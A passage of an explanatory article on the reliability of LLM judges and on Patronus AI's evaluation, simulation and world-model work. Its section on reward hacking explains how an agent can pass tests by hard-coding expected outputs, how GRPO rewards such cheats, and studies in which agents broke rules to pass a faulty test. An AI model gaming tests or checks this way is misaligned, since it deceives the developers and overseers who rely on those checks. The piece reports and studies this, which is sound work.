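Seventeen of the 20 models were biased, but only eight of them favoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. The test's weak point is its measure of quality, which relies on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini that had a rank correlation of only 0.66. If both of them underrated a strength that a judge recognised in its own answers, the judge would look biased.

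In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining advantage was effectively zero, at 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

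Judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than those attributed to "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

The two studies are compatible if models react to their own writing style, which only Yang and colleagues left in the answers. Style is harder for companies to hide than labels. Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers on five separate qualities and take a majority vote, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The obvious precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the model being tested, which a third party such as Patronus can supply. But Lynx was trained on GPT-4o's explanations and Glider on Llama's grades, so neither is fully independent of the models that customers may want to check.

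### Errors that several judges share

Averaging the scores of several judges is a common defence against the quirks of any one of them. Its limit is easy to show. Write the error of judge i as b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the judges share and eᵢ is its own. The average error of k judges is then

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

As k grows, the second part shrinks towards zero if the individual errors are independent and are not biased in one direction. The shared error b stays the same size however many judges there are, and agreement among the judges does not reveal it because they all make it.

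Judge models and the models they grade may share an idea of what makes a good assistant. Contreras (2026) found possible evidence of this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and 151 people and three leading judge models rated samples of what they actually did. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras calls the result suggestive, which is fair, since it rests on 25 models and one test that only just reached significance (p = 0.04).

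### Patronus's test of score ranges

Clearer evidence of shared error comes from a Patronus paper that Kannappan did not co-author. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked models to grade 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale and changed only the numbers on the scale. A summary that deserves the middle grade should get a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 4 on a scale from 2 to 6.

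The models did not adjust so neatly. On the 2-to-6 scale, two Llama models tended to answer 4 and two Qwen models tended to answer 2, whatever the summary was like. Models from the same family leaned the same way, and Fujinuma used this to correct them. A language model chooses a score by giving each possible number a probability. His method, contrastive decoding, runs a smaller model from the same family alongside the judge and picks the score with the highest value of

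log p_judge − λ log p_small

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.5 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.3, while the small model, which leans harder towards 4, gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the correction divides each of the judge's probabilities by the square root of the small model's. The 4 now gets 0.60 and the 5 gets 0.95, so the judge answers 5.

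Fujinuma measured the rank correlation with human grades for coherence, which is 1 if the judge puts the summaries in the same order as people do. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model he tested, were:

| Scale | Judge alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 |

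The correction's average gain is 11.7%, but nearly all of it comes from scales that few people use. On the usual 1-to-5 scale the correction made almost no difference, and for the main Llama model it made results slightly worse on two of the four scales. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not offer. Most companies would do better to keep the 1-to-5 scale. Fujinuma did not test judges trained for grading, so it is unknown whether Glider has the same bias.

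### Whether the stated reasons produced the grade

Explanations are central to Patronus's case for Glider, but they are useful for auditing only if they reflect what determined the grade. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether they do by adding labels that should not have affected the grade. In most of their tests, a judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary by the same LLM. The researchers labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as written by an older summarising program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

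The explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. When the researchers gave false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped. They changed only 5 to 22% of their verdicts when they had to write notes with quotations from the texts first, then score from those notes alone.

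When two texts are equally good, a judge has only the label to tell them apart, so these percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. The study covers only summaries and reports no margins of error, but it shows that a judge can give a plausible reason for a verdict that an irrelevant label has influenced.

Glider writes its reasons and highlights before its score, which is better than justifying a score afterwards. But it produces all three in one pass with the whole text available, so the score may not depend on the highlighted words. Deshpande and colleagues define highlights as the words that "most influence the decision", yet they obtained the training examples by asking Llama to name such words. The annotators' relevance ratings don't measure whether the highlighted words influenced the score. One could test this directly by changing the highlighted phrase to see whether the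 score moves, then doing the same with other phrases. Until someone does this, a highlight is weak evidence of why an answer failed.

### Why most flagged answers are good

Even a judge with none of these biases runs into a problem when errors are rare. Take the assistant from the earlier example, which gives 100,000 answers a day, 1% of them bad, and suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike:

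| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 flagged answers, or 8.3%, are actually bad. The judge is right 90% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.14, because a grader that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. If the company used this judge as a guardrail and blocked every answer it flagged, 11 good answers would be blocked for every bad one.

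The same judge is very useful for deciding which answers people should read. At a minute each, reviewers would need 180 hours to read the 10,800 answers it flags, compared with 1,667 hours for the full day's output, and they would find 900 bad ones. If they read 200 answers at random instead, they would find two. Kannappan's case is much stronger for this use than for automatic blocking, although the reading would still take more than 20 people working eight-hour shifts.

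A second judge could check the flagged answers. If it were also right 90% of the time and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would leave 1,800 flags, 810 of them correct. If it made the same errors, it would confirm all 10,800. The benefit of adding judges therefore depends on how many errors they share, which the company can learn only by comparing their grades with people's.

### The human work that remains

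One remedy that doesn't require people is to show the model each pair of answers in both orders and treat a verdict that changes as a tie. This exposes position bias but doubles the number of model calls. Model grading is also cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human grading would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

Checking whether those scores are right requires human labels. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out that this runs into the same problem of scale that judges were supposed to solve. To reduce the labeling, their method draws 20 random samples of answers and has other models grade them. It then picks the sample on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set, and people label only that sample.

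In tests with 5 to 50 human labels, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels on average than random selection to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example where experts charge $500 an hour and take five minutes per label, it cut the labels needed from 50 to 25 and saved $1,041.67. The advantage holds on average, but the method beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials.

A small human sample can also correct the judge's estimate of the overall error rate. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the company subtracts the average difference between their grades from the judge's estimate. In the example above, the judge flags 10.8% of answers, and the correction would be about 9.8 points. But with 200 human labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, three times that of the human sample alone, because the judge's many false alarms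 add noise. Giving the judge less weight avoids this loss, but when the error rate is this low, even the best weighting would save only about 7% of the human labels.

Measuring how many bad answers the judge misses takes more work, because the misses are among the answers it passed. If 1% of answers are bad, people have to read about 10,000 at random to find 100 bad ones, which takes 167 hours at a minute each. Those 100 would be enough to estimate a 90% catch rate to within about three points. A company could save most of that time by writing bad answers itself, but Lynx's weak result on naturally occurring errors is a reason not to rely on invented ones alone.

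*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up such systems, describes a routine for this checking. A domain expert reviews the data before anyone builds the judge. Developers then revise the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the expert well enough, and they go back to the expert periodically or whenever the product changes significantly.

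## From grading answers to testing agents in simulated environments

A judge that reads only final answers misses much of what an agent does. Suppose an agent handles a customer's refund and reports that the money is on its way. The message may be polite and consistent with company policy, but the agent may have refunded the wrong order or issued the refund twice. The judge would need the payment system's records to detect either error.

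Errors also build up over a long task. If each step fails independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, which gives the 63% failure rate that VentureBeat cited in December 2025. The formula overstates the failure rate for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes.

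In Patronus AI's *Research and engineering under one roof*, Kannappan calls for far more than that: the equivalent of "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. By the same formula, each step of a 100-step task could then fail only about once in ten million times. To confirm the overall figure with 95% confidence, somebody would have to check about 300,000 tasks without finding a failure, which is too many for people to check by hand.

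### Percival and the difficulty of reading traces

In May 2025 Patronus launched Percival, a debugger for agents. It takes a trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Percival identifies the step that caused the problem, summarises the problem in plain language and suggests fixes. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI debuts new Percival tool for fixing AI agent malfunctions* (2025) explains that this is useful because bad data from a task's third step may not cause a visible fault until the fifth or sixth.

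Patronus told VentureBeat that early customers had cut the time they spent analysing a workflow from about an hour to 60 to 90 seconds. This figure does not measure whether the diagnoses were right, and a developer who trusts a wrong one may lose more time than the faster analysis saved.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a test that Kannappan co-authored and Patronus released alongside Percival, gives reason for doubt. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched for information or fixed software bugs. Eight general-purpose models then had to find each error and name its type. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the search traces and 5% on the programming traces, or about 11% overall. It did much better at finding the right step in the search traces, at 55%, so the overall score understates how much it could help a developer.

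The length of the traces was one obstacle. Search traces averaged about 287,000 tokens, about 35 times Glider's maximum, and three of the eight models could not process the programming traces at all. All eight models are now old, and Percival was not among them.

The annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, which supports Kannappan's complaint about the hours developers spend on traces. But the same study found that models from early 2025 were poor substitutes for the annotators.

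### Generative Simulators

Patronus then set out to train agents as well as diagnose them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The training environment consists of tasks, tools and a reward function that calculates the score. Developers usually build these by hand, and a fixed set of tasks stops being useful once the model has mastered it.

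Patronus AI's *Generative Simulators* (December 2025) proposes that LLMs write the environment and keep changing it. The input is a difficulty level and a plain-language instruction such as "add more tools". One LLM writes a task, picks the tools and writes the reward function. A second LLM discards tasks that do not suit the agent's current ability. The agent attempts the rest, and training adjusts it according to its scores. The second LLM then studies the failures and rewrites the instruction, asking for harder tasks if the average score has reached a set threshold and similar or easier ones otherwise. The process produces a trained agent and a report on its performance.

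The five-page paper argues a position and reports no experimental results. The company told VentureBeat that training in its environments had raised task completion rates by 10 to 20%, but did not give the starting rates. An agent that began at 50% would have reached 55 to 60% if the company meant a relative increase, or 60 to 70% if it meant percentage points.

### Digital World Models

In June 2026 Patronus announced a $50 million funding round led by Greenfield Partners, along with a preview of its first Digital World Model. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so an agent can practise without the real software. The model takes as input the starting state of the files or databases, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, the rules of the domain and the agent's latest action. Developers can also add directions, for instance that a tool should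 fail. The model then generates the text that the real tool might have returned.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) describes the research behind it. Most LLMs write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, so it can set a parcel's arrival date first and then fill in a depot and delivery fee that match it. Deshpande trained several such models on 239,403 records of agents working in nine environments.

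He then used one of them to train agents for environments it had never seen. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, a small model from Liquid AI improved from 5.7% to 53.6%. The same agent reached about 48% when it practised in a world model built from an ordinary LLM, so most of the gain did not depend on diffusion. Across nine combinations of agent and environment, the diffusion model had an average advantage of 5.3 points.

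Four industry experts rated 100 of the simulator's predicted responses an average of 4.75 out of 5 for realism and 4.25 for correctness. The predictions got worse over long tasks, passing 96.8% of automatic checks in the first five turns but 91.7% after the 25th. Even at the higher rate, only about 44% of 25-turn simulations would be free of errors if errors were independent. The true share may be higher because errors tend to cluster, but the simulator's errors still compound, as do those of the agents it trains. Kannappan wants simulations that run for as long as ten weeks, according to The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026).

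*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), another Patronus paper, tested how well 20 models could predict an environment's response. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%, and 631 of the 1,632 tasks went unsolved by any model. Accuracy fell as actions affected more of the environment. This is a serious weakness in a simulator for office work, where changing a customer's record may alter several other systems.

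Patronus AI's own comparison is more flattering. In a chart in *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence*, the company's model beats two leading general-purpose models on coding, dialogue, research and general tool use. It scores lowest of the three on graphical interfaces, where an agent uses windows, menus and buttons. This weakness is not surprising, since Deshpande tested only text environments, but much office work happens on such screens. Most of the public benchmarks listed for the four wins supplied training data for Deshpande's models. If Patronus trained its commercial model on the same data, that model had an advantage.

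### What Kannappan now argues

Kannappan said in the funding announcement from Patronus AI (2026) that "benchmarks were never the destination." He said static tests show whether a model can answer a narrow question, but not whether an agent can recover from failure or work reliably through a long task. Six months earlier, he had complained to VentureBeat that benchmarks miss the interruptions and changes of context in real work. His co-founder, Rebecca Qian, said in the same article that "benchmarks have become environments" and that the distinction between training and evaluation had collapsed.

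In 2023 Qian had already told BigDATAwire that evaluation should be continuous and not confined to static test sets. Companies used grades to help decide whether to trust a model, and grades are now also used to change the model. *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* (Solomon and Cahana, 2026) makes the commercial case for this, arguing that improving the models themselves benefits every application built on them. Solomon and Cahana work for Notable Capital, which has invested in Patronus.

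Kannappan still objects to manual review, which he says "does not scale" once AI systems operate across millions of workflows. In a simulation, a developer can make a payment system time out a thousand times and see what the agent does, instead of relying on spot-checks and waiting months for a timeout to happen to a customer. But these cases are not a random sample of real work, so the pass rate in a simulation does not give the error rate in use. A company still has to check real traces to learn that rate.

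The method also works best where software can verify success, which is why Patronus began with software engineering and finance. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) repeats Kannappan's remark to TechCrunch that many more areas are "very non-verifiable or very hard to verify".

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the check tests the program on three lists. The agent can write a program that only prints the expected answers for those three lists, which passes the check but can't sort any other list.

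When a company uses the check only for inspection, this mistake misleads it about one program. In training, the mistake also teaches the agent to cheat. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Deshpande used, has an agent attempt the same task several times and gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Say that seven of eight attempts are honest but fail, with a reward of 0, and the eighth cheats and gets 1. The cheat's weight is +2.65 and each honest attempt's is −0.38. A judge that is fooled only occasionally can therefore do a lot of damage, and any consistent bias it has becomes something for the agent to exploit.

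Qian told VentureBeat that reward hacking is "fundamentally a problem when systems are static", like students learning to cheat on a test, and that a changing environment is harder to exploit. New tasks stop an agent from memorising answers, but they help less if one LLM writes every reward function and makes the same kind of mistake each time.

Glenn Solomon, an investor in Patronus, told the press in June 2026 that the company "is really good at spotting the hacks."

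Patronus's own research supports a more cautious view. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well models could detect cheating in 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of which contained no cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three engineers reviewed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw each one alone.

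The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but by its own definition the score is a macro F1, which averages performance on cheating and honest sessions. A coin toss would score about 50% on this even mix of the two, so GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing when it was given one session at a time. It is therefore better to give a judge several attempts at once, which is easy in training because GRPO already produces them.

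Cruder cheating is easier to catch. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), who do not work for Patronus, gave agents programming problems with tests that were easy to cheat on, and found an LLM judge highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Both studies tested general-purpose models, so neither supports nor refutes Solomon's claim about Patronus.

The way a developer describes the grading to agents also affects how often they cheat. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test that honest code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, and only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Among agents in teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the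 team instructions, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

From the second round on, team members could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled any code that had passed the tests as accepted, so a successful cheat appeared as an approved solution.

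### Whether Patronus is a neutral third party

Early customers called Patronus the "Moody's of AI" when it sold evaluations to companies choosing between models. It now says it works with most of the leading AI laboratories, and Kannappan told VentureBeat that its fifteenfold revenue growth in 2025 came largely from its training environments. A company that depends on model makers for its income has a reason not to embarrass them, even if its staff are honest. Moody's has a similar conflict of interest, since bond issuers pay it to rate their debt.

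A more concrete problem is that models may be trained on the same material used to test them. In 2023 Qian told BigDATAwire that Patronus tested models on inputs they had not seen. By December 2025 the company was advertising in *Introducing Generative Simulators* that teams in "all major labs" used FinanceBench as an environment in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. If so, high FinanceBench scores, possibly including the 92% from 2026, partly reflect training on the benchmark. The same could happen with newer tests, even if everyone acts in good faith. A laboratory that buys Patronus's environments trains its models on Patronus's idea of good work, and those models would probably do better on a Patronus test than a rival laboratory's models would.

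There is a reasonable case on the other side. Patronus has no general-purpose chatbot to promote, and it sells to competing laboratories, so favouring one would risk losing the others. Kannappan calls the laboratories' internal evaluation teams his biggest competitors, and they have a more direct stake in the results than he does. Patronus has also released the data behind several of its papers, so outsiders can check the findings, and it published the poor result on graphical interfaces, which it could have left out of the chart.

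That openness does not extend to the private environments it sells. GlobeBench adds another conflict, because it ranks world models and Patronus sells one.

Patronus's neutrality matters less than it did to companies that deploy AI, because Patronus has withdrawn its evaluation platform. On a page updated in October 2026, MongoDB (2024) describes LLM evaluation as Patronus's "earlier work". A bank that wants an outside opinion today has to find another evaluator, and should ask which model makers pay that evaluator and whether the models under test have trained on its material.
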